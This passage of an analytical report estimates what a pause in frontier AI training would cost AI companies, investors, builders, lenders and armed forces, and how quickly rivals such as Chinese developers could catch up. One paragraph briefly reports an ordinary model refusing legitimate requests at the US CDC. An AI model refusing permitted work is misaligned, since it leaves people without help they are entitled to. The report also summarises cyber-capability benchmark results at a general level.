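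Few other developers have reserves on this scale. OpenAI would enter a pause with flat revenue and a compute bill about as large as its sales. It would therefore have more to gain from cutting research, but less room for error if its contracts require it to pay the full amount.

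## Estimate what investors, lenders and builders lose

Even if an AI company's sales and profits held up during a pause, its investors could lose a great deal, because its share price depends mostly on later profits.

### How a share price contains growth

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. Investors pay less for a profit that is further away, because they could earn a return elsewhere while they wait and because the profit may never come. The discount rate turns this into a yearly percentage. At 10%, $1 due in a year is worth 91 cents today, and $1 due in two years is worth 83 cents. A company that earned the same profit *P* every year forever would be worth

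*P*/1.1 + *P*/1.1² + *P*/1.1³ + … = *P*/0.10

or ten times its yearly profit. Investors who pay much more than that usually expect profits to grow.

Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 comes to $3.9 billion a year. If that profit never grew, it would be worth about $39 billion at a 10% discount rate, or 4% of the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in May. Even at a 5% discount rate, the share would be only 8%.

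This calculation overstates the losses from a training-only pause, because the pause would also cut research spending. The table adds that spending back in two ways. All figures are before tax.

| | Yearly profit ($bn) | Value with no growth ($bn) | Share of $965bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as reported | 3.9 | 39 | 4% |
| Half of compute added back | 15.1 | 151 | 16% |
| Research cost inferred from margin | 17.0 | 170 | 18% |

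The second row assumes that research took half of the quarter's $5.6 billion compute bill. The third row draws on *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026), which reports that Anthropic's 80% margin leaves out the cost of training. If serving customers cost the other 20% of revenue, research took about $3.3 billion of the compute bill. Both results are close to the lowest published valuation. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that New Constructs, a research firm, said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion.

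The gap between Anthropic's price and its no-growth value has widened since May. The company was worth nearly $2.2 trillion on December 3, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). Its third-quarter profit with research costs added back was at most $4.4 billion, which gives a no-growth value of $176 billion, or 8% of the price.

More than 80% of Anthropic's $965 billion price depends on growth, whichever figures we use. If the company earned nothing for five years, it would then need profits of about $155 billion a year to justify that price, 40 times the second-quarter rate.

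But not all growth comes from training. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, while the cost of switching suppliers keeps business customers in place for longer. If that is right, part of the share price rests on the customers Anthropic already has. The no-growth value shows how much investors are betting on growth, but it is too low to forecast what the shares would be worth during a pause.

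Another way to estimate the loss is to treat a worldwide pause as a delay. Suppose it pushes all of Anthropic's future profits back by its own length and changes nothing else. At a 10% discount rate, the shares lose value as follows:

| Delay | Value lost | Loss on $2.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | $100 billion |
| 2 years | 17% | $380 billion |
| 5 years | 38% | $830 billion |
| 10 years | 61% | $1,350 billion |

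Profits earned during the pause would reduce these losses a little. The compute contracts would increase them, because payments would still be due on the original dates while profits would come later. The table also assumes that Anthropic's market would be the same after the pause as before it. That is reasonable for the six-month pause but not for the US-only pause, during which foreign companies could take its customers.

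### The market reaction of September 14, 2026

Investors had their first good chance to price in a slowdown on Monday, September 14. Amodei had called for one that Saturday, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other AI leaders had quickly supported him. The table combines morning prices in New York from *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) with full-day falls from *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026).

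| Company | Main link to AI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells AI chips | −3.3% over the day |
| AMD | Sells AI chips | −4% over the day |
| Micron | Sells memory | About −5% over the day |
| ASML | Makes chip-making machines | −6% over the day |
| SoftBank | Owns part of OpenAI | −13% over the day |
| Alphabet | Runs data centres, trains models | Almost +2% in the morning |
| Microsoft | Runs data centres | +1.6% in the morning |
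| Meta | Runs data centres, trains models | About +1.4% in the morning |
| Amazon | Runs data centres | About −1.6% in the morning |

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which follows the shares of chip companies, fell almost 6% during the morning. Some chip shares recovered later, including AMD's, which had been down between 5% and 6%. A fund that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost only 0.5% over the day, so investors seem to have mostly moved money between technology companies rather than out of them.

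Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres if AI keeps improving quickly, but if progress slows, they can stop building and collect the returns on what they already own. Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell. Luria compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when the company built fewer warehouses, kept using the ones it had, and had much more cash left over.

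Anthropic's contracts support Luria's reasoning. The ones Tully examined are largely non-cancellable, and Microsoft and Amazon are among the suppliers, so in a pause both companies could keep collecting rent on existing data centres without having to build more. Amazon's fall fits this reasoning less well, since Amazon should have benefited for the same reason as Microsoft.

Dan Ives, another technology analyst, doubted that spending would fall at all. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and that China was not slowing down. The Chinese developer Z.ai had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

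Luria and Ives explain Meta's rise differently, and only Luria's explanation would apply in a worldwide pause. Meta could save money on construction, but it could not catch up because it would have to stop training too. Ives's argument also implies that Nvidia's sales would hold up, which investors did not seem to expect that morning.

Other news was bad for shares that day. Brent crude oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates that week. Higher rates make distant profits worth less today. If investors expect a company's profits to grow 5% a year forever, raising the discount rate from 10% to 10.5% cuts the company's value by 9%, so a modest change in rates could explain falls as large as Nvidia's. It would not easily explain why Alphabet and Microsoft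 rose, so the split between rising and falling shares is better evidence about the slowdown than the falls alone.

Even without the other news, we couldn't work out the cost of a pause from one day's prices. A share price moves by roughly the change in the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. Nvidia's 3.3% fall could mean investors thought a pause had become 10 percentage points more likely and would destroy a third of the company's value, or that a slowdown had become 33 points more likely and would destroy a tenth. It was also unclear what event investors were reacting to. Nobody had enacted anything, Amodei had asked for slower progress, not a halt, and President Trump called the concerns a hoax. Luria himself said the companies were "not actually slowing down" until they announced a moratorium on training.

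The day's trading also gave no direct price for OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies with the most at stake, because neither had listed its shares. SoftBank's shares were the closest substitute, and they fell the most.

Anthropic's shares have traded since November 19, and their price moves so much that the effect of a small change in the odds of a pause would be hard to detect. They sold for $83 in the offering and fell as low as $73.85 the following week. On November 30 they rose 15.9%, during a debate about proposals to slow some AI development, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By December 3 they had reached $122.14. The company's value therefore rose by nearly $900 billion in less than two weeks, although no pause had begun or ended. That is more than the table above gives for a five-year delay.

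### From data centres to the wider economy

A pause would affect other people's jobs most directly through construction. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that spending on data centres and the equipment inside them runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP (the value of everything the country produces). Furman, an economist, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the effect of this spending.

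Furman calculated that by the third quarter of 2026, the spending exceeded its 2015 to 2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. But Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending pays for imports, including close to 90% of the computers, and GDP counts only what a country produces. The extra spending also pushes up interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. In the model, the buildout alone has raised GDP by about 0.3%, while the buildout and the rise in share prices together have raised it by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people.

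In Furman's model, if the building stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Output would be about $250 billion a year lower by the end, but this would be "nothing resembling a recession". Furman cautions that this is a single model.

A training-only pause might slow the boom without reversing it. In the fleet example, chip makers would still sell more than in the previous year if a pause freed a fifth of all chips. Furman's simulations cover a similar slowdown. If data-centre spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP above trend, the buildout will have raised GDP by about 0.45% by the end of 2028, compared with about 0.7% if spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year. Levelling off would therefore cost about a quarter of a percent of GDP, or $85 billion a year, before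 any loss from falling share prices.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has a higher estimate. He thinks AI investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). That matches the extra spending Furman found before subtracting imports, so the two estimates may differ partly because they treat imports differently.

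The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined a collapse of the AI boom in its October 2026 forecasts. *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026), from the Chinese news site 中财网, reports the IMF's downside case, in which investors lose faith in AI's profits and cut spending sharply, reducing global GDP by 1.1% by 2028 and US GDP by 1.8%. 葛 (2026), in *IMF答一财*, reports smaller losses from an unwinding of AI investment: up to 0.4 points of global GDP, 1.3 of investment and 0.6 of consumption. The two reports may describe different scenarios.

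A loss of 1.8% of US GDP would be about $600 billion a year, more than twice the loss in Furman's reversal. But the IMF's downside case starts when people discover that AI is less useful or profitable than they hoped. In a pause, existing models would keep earning money, and investors could still expect better ones later. I therefore treat the IMF's figure as an upper estimate for the open-ended pause and expect a much smaller loss from the six-month one.

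Builders in the United States would lose less than the headline spending figure, because only about a quarter of the extra spending, roughly $110 billion a year, pays for American work. Much of that work is construction, since imports make up only about 10% of construction costs. Chip and memory makers in Asia would bear most of the remaining loss, and the IMF expects the richer Asian stock markets to fall the most.

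Some builders could find other work, because the AI boom has crowded out other projects. Furman found that cost-adjusted spending on non-residential construction, excluding data centres and power, had fallen 13% in a year. Home building shrank at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter while investment in computers grew at 37.4%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Lower interest rates would help both kinds of construction recover, but an electrician who has moved to a remote data-centre site could be out of work for months first.

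A pause should have little effect on productivity at first. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI has so far had little effect on American productivity or employment. It also finds that the AI boom has driven up the price of memory chips, so a pause might make phones and laptops a little cheaper.

### Debt and leases

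Technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly from profits, but now they borrow heavily. The Bank of England expects the largest ones to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be more than double last year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, puts the share at about 10%, up from less than 1% two years ago, in IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026). AI debt, counted more broadly, had reached about $450 billion by October, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*.

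Lenders are safer than shareholders because a borrower has to pay them first. Suppose a builder borrows $8 billion to build a $10 billion data centre and leases it to an AI company for $1.5 billion a year. If the loan runs for 12 years at 7%, the builder owes the lender about $1.0 billion a year. During a pause, the AI company would still owe its rent even if half of the building stood idle, so the AI company's shareholders would take the first loss.

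Non-cancellable contracts protect lenders for as long as the AI company can pay, which in Anthropic's case could be years. If it couldn't pay, the builder would have to find a new tenant while other data centres also had empty space. If rents had fallen by 40%, the building would bring in $0.9 billion a year, which would not be enough for the builder to cover the loan. Smaller companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out have less to fall back on, and their shares also came under pressure on September 14.

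It is hard to tell who would bear the losses after that. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that companies increasingly use debt structures that hide the real risk. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing complex, circular and opaque. In circular financing, suppliers invest in their own customers. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia bought into a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares in November, and Anthropic spends much of its money on computing from companies like these. A pause could reduce both such a supplier's sales and the value of its stake.

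### Paper losses and lost output

If Anthropic's value fell from $2.2 trillion to its no-growth value of $176 billion, shareholders would lose about $2 trillion. But the data centres and models would still exist, and customers could still use them. A lower share price mostly changes how much existing owners could sell their shares for. It reduces output only if people respond by spending, lending or investing less.

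When share prices fall, American households cut their yearly spending by about 2% of their losses, according to a common rule used in Bivens's *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*. In Bivens's example, share prices fall from 40 times profits to 30, and households lose $10 trillion and spend $200 billion less, about 0.65% of GDP. By the same rule, a $2 trillion loss on Anthropic shares would reduce spending by $40 billion, or 0.1% of GDP. The true effect would be smaller, because other companies and foreign investors own many of the shares.

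A general fall in AI shares would matter much more, because so much American wealth depends on them. Households would feel it mainly through their pensions and savings, even if they had never used a chatbot.

We also shouldn't add shareholders' losses to a company's lost future profits. The share price falls because investors expect those lower profits, so adding the two would count the same loss twice.

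Some paper losses reflect real ones. If better models would have let hospitals treat more patients, and Anthropic would have earned part of the benefit, then the fall in its share price partly reflects treatment that patients will get later or not at all. Other paper losses might have happened without a pause. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) reports that Bailey warned in November that investors may be paying for gains that arrive late or never. If shares are overpriced, a pause would only bring forward a fall that was coming, though people would probably blame the pause for it.

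### Would an early announcement cost less?

Shareholders would gain little from advance warning of a pause. If a government announced in January that a pause would start a year later, and investors believed it, share prices would fall in January. The fall would be somewhat smaller than for an immediate pause, because companies would have another year of progress first.

Builders and lenders would gain much more from a warning. In the data-centre example, a warning before construction starts might cost the builder only some planning fees, while a surprise pause halfway through would leave it with an unfinished building and billions of dollars of debt. A warning would also let AI companies stop signing contracts they would later regret. Probably less than a quarter of the projected spending on the buildout has happened so far. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports a projection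 that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year, and spending in the first two years has been below that average.

A surprise pause would also be riskier for the financial system. The Bank of England warns that hedge funds with large debts may have to sell quickly in a crisis, which pushes prices down further, though it says swings in AI shares have so far had limited effects on other markets. Governments would have less room to help than in past crises. Athanasios Vamvakidis, an IMF official, said that public finances are stretched and that central banks will concentrate on inflation unless prices start to fall. Furman's mild result depends partly on the Federal Reserve cutting interest rates as the economy weakens. The Fed might cut them less if high oil prices kept inflation up.

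The main drawback of a long warning is that it would give AI companies a strong reason to train as much as possible before the deadline. They might rent every chip they could find, so chip orders would rise sharply and then collapse, and models would be more capable when the pause began than if it had begun immediately. A ban on starting unusually large training runs during the notice period could limit the rush, but that would start part of the pause early.

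The six-month pause would probably cost least if it were announced a few months ahead with a fixed end date, because builders could slow down without cancelling much. An open-ended pause has no end date to announce, but its backers could publish the conditions for ending it, so that lenders had some basis for judging whether a half-built data centre was worth finishing.

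## Judge what armed forces and intelligence agencies would lose

Armed forces don't sell AI, so a pause would not hurt them the way it would AI companies and their investors. Their losses would depend partly on whether their opponents stopped training too.

Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has published its plans for AI and spent much of 2026 in court against one of its suppliers.

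### What they use AI for

The most widespread use is office work. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to give leading models to three million civilian and military staff through a platform called GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who said they could do four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official blamed missing connections, since GenAI.mil offered no API, could not run agents the official had built and had no access to the official's inbox. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the department could get much more out of existing models, which a pause would not prevent.

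Analysts also use models to sort intelligence and help choose targets. According to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon analysed intelligence data with Claude through Maven, a system supplied by the software company Palantir. A model in Maven can only work with the intelligence it receives, so data matter at least as much as the model's version. In his strategy, Hegseth orders every part of the department to list its data and gives officials seven days to justify refusing a request for data. Newer models help too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven's users liked recent versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. But Michael had led the Pentagon's side of its dispute with Anthropic, so his comparison isn't neutral.

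Using AI agents to plan a battle depends more on model quality, because a long plan gives an agent more chances to make a serious mistake. One of the strategy's seven main projects would develop agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If that is also true of other models, a worldwide pause would delay such weapons for every army, which many people would consider a benefit.

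Some of these models run on classified networks. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a family of models made for national security, since March 2025. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Government users sometimes need a tailored version because an ordinary one refuses legitimate requests, as one did at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. A middle pause would still allow such tailoring.

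| Use | Value of a newer version | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistants | Low to moderate | Links to email and files, staff training |
| Intelligence and targeting | Moderate | Data, links to other systems, skilled analysts |
| Planning agents | High | Testing, links to command systems |
| Cyber operations | High, and relative to the opponent's | Access to networks, speed of repairs |

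These rough ratings suggest that most military users could manage with present models for a year or two if their opponents had to do the same. Losing the models altogether would be worse, and the later it happened, the worse it would be. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, argues that AI is becoming part of how the military acquires, filters and acts on information.

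### How quickly they want new models

Hegseth wrote in the strategy, "The Department cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the department's AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and to make this a main criterion when buying models. A monthly board would waive any rules that got in the way, except those set by law. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

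Security approval has taken much longer than 30 days. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get clearance for top-secret projects. A company goes through that vetting only once, but cloud providers and the Pentagon also test every new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. Engineers can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so they must get approval for a complete replacement with each upgrade. Hegseth announced early in 2026 that Grok would join the department's networks, but a government version reached GenAI.mil only around the end of August.

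There is no good public data on how old the models on classified networks are. Hegseth's complaint suggests that some were at least several months old in January.

A slow approval process would delay the effects of a pause. If approval takes six months, a model released the day before a pause would reach military users six months later. They would keep receiving new models throughout a six-month pause, and the gap would come afterwards. In a longer worldwide pause, the department would also catch up with the newest public models, leaving its users with better models than they had at the start. If the department meets its 30-day approval target, however, users will notice a pause after a month.

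The Pentagon gets these models cheaply because businesses and consumers pay for most of their development. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years. If research takes half of Anthropic's compute, that full amount would have paid for less than four days of its research compute in the third quarter of 2026. A military that wanted better models during a pause on commercial training would need a far larger AI budget.

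### What happened when the Pentagon removed Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how hard it is to replace a model that an army already uses.

Hegseth wanted every AI contract to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company. In early March the department gave its units 180 days to remove Claude.

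Several civilian agencies cut off access within days, but the military needed longer. The 180 days ran out at the start of September, and on September 10 Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. Palantir's work, including Maven, had moved months earlier. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, about seven months after the order and a month past the deadline.

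Accounts differ on how disruptive this was. Michael said the change had "been great", and Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief saw no operational impact. Both men had an interest in a smooth handover. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a newspaper report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon kept using it after the order. The department also chose a complete break rather than check how each contractor used Claude. Judges who ruled for the government accepted that checking would have brought "delay, expense, and uncertainty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Probably nobody had a full list of where Claude was running.

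The military managed because it could switch to models from OpenAI, xAI and others. It would have had no such choice in a general shutdown, so we can infer little from the episode about how bad a shutdown would be. The episode does show that replacing even one supplier takes months of work. A training-only pause would spare the military that work because it could keep using the models it has. Michael thinks the Pentagon's mistake was to depend on a single model, because the leading company changes so often. The leader would change much less during a worldwide pause, but a second supplier would still protect an army if one model failed or its maker had a dispute with the government.

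The legal dispute continues, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down one designation and the wider ban, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

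The two courts also disagreed about unchanging models. Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company couldn't, because a deployed Claude model is static and Anthropic has no access to it. The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

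That answer is reasonable while everyone else is upgrading, but in a worldwide pause every army would be using unchanged models. The risk the appeals court had in mind would also nearly disappear, since the only new versions a supplier could alter would be maintenance updates.

### Why an unchanged model can lose value

Some military work has little to do with the enemy's AI. A model that schedules fuel deliveries saves the same number of staff hours whatever software the enemy has. But a model that predicts where an enemy will attack is less useful if the enemy has a better model that can anticipate its predictions.

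Cyber operations offer the best measurements of how quickly a fixed model could fall behind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, for tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. Models released since February have beaten both projections.

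The table shows how much longer an opponent's tasks could become if two countries started level and only one of them paused.

| Length of the one-sided pause | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 2 years | 8 times | 34 times |

An opponent that could handle tasks 34 times as long would not necessarily do 34 times as much damage. It might also start behind, and China's developers, for example, might not keep up this pace if American companies stopped. Still, a country that starts eight months behind and keeps progressing at the leader's old speed would catch up after eight months, a third of the way through the US-only pause.

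A worldwide pause would leave each country roughly where it was relative to the others. The leading country would keep its lead, so its generals might accept the pause more readily than the generals of a country that was catching up.

### Cyber defence

Cyber defence is the hardest case for a training-only pause, because recent models have become much better at attacking and defenders can't limit attackers to old ones. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through one of AISI's simulated company networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In December the institute reported that OpenAI's newest models could take over the hardest network it had built. Nobody was defending these networks, so the tests don't measure how well a defender with the same models could resist.

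Even one new version can make a large difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared OpenAI's Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. On the hard challenges, Astra succeeded 39% of the time and Sol 17%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

A simple example shows why it matters who has the newer model. Suppose a network has 100 hidden flaws, and each model finds a share of them equal to its success rate on the hard challenges. The defender searches first and repairs every flaw it finds, and then the attacker searches. The lower figure in each range assumes that the better model finds every flaw the weaker one does, and that two copies of the same model find the same flaws. The higher figure assumes that the searches are independent.

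| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Flaws the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | Sol | 0 to 14 |
| Astra | Astra | 0 to 24 |
| Sol | Astra | 22 to 32 |
| Astra | Sol | 0 to 10 |

The defender does worst when it has an old model and the attacker has a new one, which is the danger in a US-only pause. If both sides stay on Sol, the defender is at least as safe as if both had moved to Astra. A model's success rate on a set of challenges isn't really the share of flaws it would find in a network, but the rows would probably stay in the same order with better numbers.

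The example also assumes that defenders repair every flaw before anyone attacks. But a hospital or power company can take months to install a repair, and a new model may expose more flaws before the old ones are fixed. The best military argument for a worldwide pause is that it would give defenders time to fix the flaws existing models can find, leaving fewer for attackers with the same models to exploit.

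A pause would also end the head starts that defenders get from early access to new models. Anthropic first made Mythos available to selected partners for defensive work, so they could look for flaws before most attackers had a model that strong. But a pause would slow the spread of similar abilities to people whom no company monitors. In 2025 open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by six to 10 months. AISI later found an even narrower gap, though it cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the latest jumps. If developers of open-weight models had to stop as well, defenders would keep whatever lead they had when the pause began.

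I think a worldwide pause of up to two years would, on balance, help defenders if everyone obeyed it. A US-only pause would hurt American defenders more with each month it lasted. An open-ended pause is harder to judge, because a single secret training programme would have years to build a model that no defender could match. Military planners will worry about that possibility even if it seems unlikely, and it gives them a reason to ask for an exemption.

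### Would governments exempt their own training?

Governments often exempt national security from technology rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. American officials have also made exceptions to their own restrictions on AI. Trump's order in February told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, yet the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos by about mid-April. In June, after export controls had taken Mythos 5 out of service, the government restored it first to selected companies and federal agencies.

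These examples concern the use of models, so they are only indirect evidence about training, but they suggest that security agencies would expect special treatment. If only the US paused and its opponents kept training, a department that considers slowness more dangerous than imperfect alignment would almost certainly ask to keep training too. A worldwide pause might be different, because governments have accepted limits on their own weapons when they could check that others did the same, as with nuclear tests. Leaders who agreed to a pause because they feared losing control of AI would also have little reason to think a military model was safer than a commercial one.

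An exemption for frontier training could undo much of a pause. The Pentagon buys its frontier models, so AI companies would train new ones under government contract, using chips and researchers that the pause had left idle. A programme as large as OpenAI's research at the end of 2025 would need about 850,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the compute that a middle pause would free at the five largest developers. That would be enough to keep one leading company advancing at close to its old speed. The United States could afford such a programme. For comparison, Anthropic's research computing costs roughly $20 billion a year, about 2% of an American defence budget of around $1 trillion.

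Businesses and the public would then bear most of the pause's burden but get little of its protection. They would keep using old models while stronger and possibly dangerous ones were developed in secret, with fewer outsiders to test them. Other governments could not tell whether the secret work was defensive, and would probably start secret programs of their own.

Companies might also find it hard to refuse. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent from the appeals court's ruling on Anthropic that the company's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. A company that had stopped training out of concern for safety could face that pressure too.

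A narrower exemption would do much less harm. Armed forces could run existing models without limit and fine-tune them on classified data, up to a fixed amount of compute. Fine-tuning can take so little compute that even a low limit would allow useful work. Inspectors with security clearance could measure each run's compute without reading the data. The exemption would probably be enough for office work and most intelligence analysis. It would not satisfy a cyber commander who suspected a rival of secretly training a stronger model, because only inspections of the rival's data centres could confirm or rule that out.

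## Work out what rivals gain if they keep training

A company loses more from a pause when its customers can buy something newer from a competitor. The number of competitors that could offer that depends on how widely the pause applies.

### Who could still train

| Who pauses | Who may still train | How customers reach newer models |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Every other developer | Change supplier |
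| One country (the US) | Developers in China and elsewhere | Buy access from abroad, or run open-weight models at home |
| Every country with frontier developers | Developers too small for the rule to cover, and anyone who cheats | Mostly they can't |

Anthropic has conceded that one company stopping alone would achieve much less. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company argued in a June report that a laboratory that stopped while others continued would fall behind without making AI much safer.

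In a US-only pause, American customers could use Chinese models without sending any data to China, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai by downloading the weights and running the model on its own cloud servers. An American cloud company could do the same with chips freed by the pause. In *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital writes that it thinks most American AI startups already use Chinese open-weight models somewhere in their products.

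### How far behind the rivals are

On Epoch AI's index of general ability, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measures ability with item response theory, which gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, chosen to best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves half the tasks at a given difficulty, a model 400 points stronger solves about 91% of them. To convert a gap into months, an analyst finds the earlier American model with the same score. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so it was about six months behind. On cyber tasks, it matched a Claude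 model released four months earlier, in February 2026.

Most other 2026 estimates of the gap are between four and eight months. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring, while DeepSeek itself acknowledged a gap of three to six months in its technical paper. Epoch AI found that open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

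The main dispute is over Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released in July. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that China had caught up. On one index, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than K3. But thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and probably six, because it seemed to do better on benchmarks than in real use. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

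The gap can look much smaller when measured in per cent. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. Such figures depend heavily on the choice of test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 95.5%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Nearly every good model now passes the science test, so it can't show much difference between them.

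Six months is therefore a fair estimate of the American lead in mid-2026. It may have grown since, because Z.ai has missed its November date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5.

### When a paused company loses its lead

Suppose a company or country has a lead of *L* months when it pauses, and its rival advances at a fraction *r* of the speed at which the frontier had been moving. The rival draws level after

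*L* / *r* months

Chinese developers have stayed roughly the same distance behind the frontier for three years, so on average they have advanced about as fast as it has. If they kept that pace during a pause (*r* = 1), a six-month lead would last six months.

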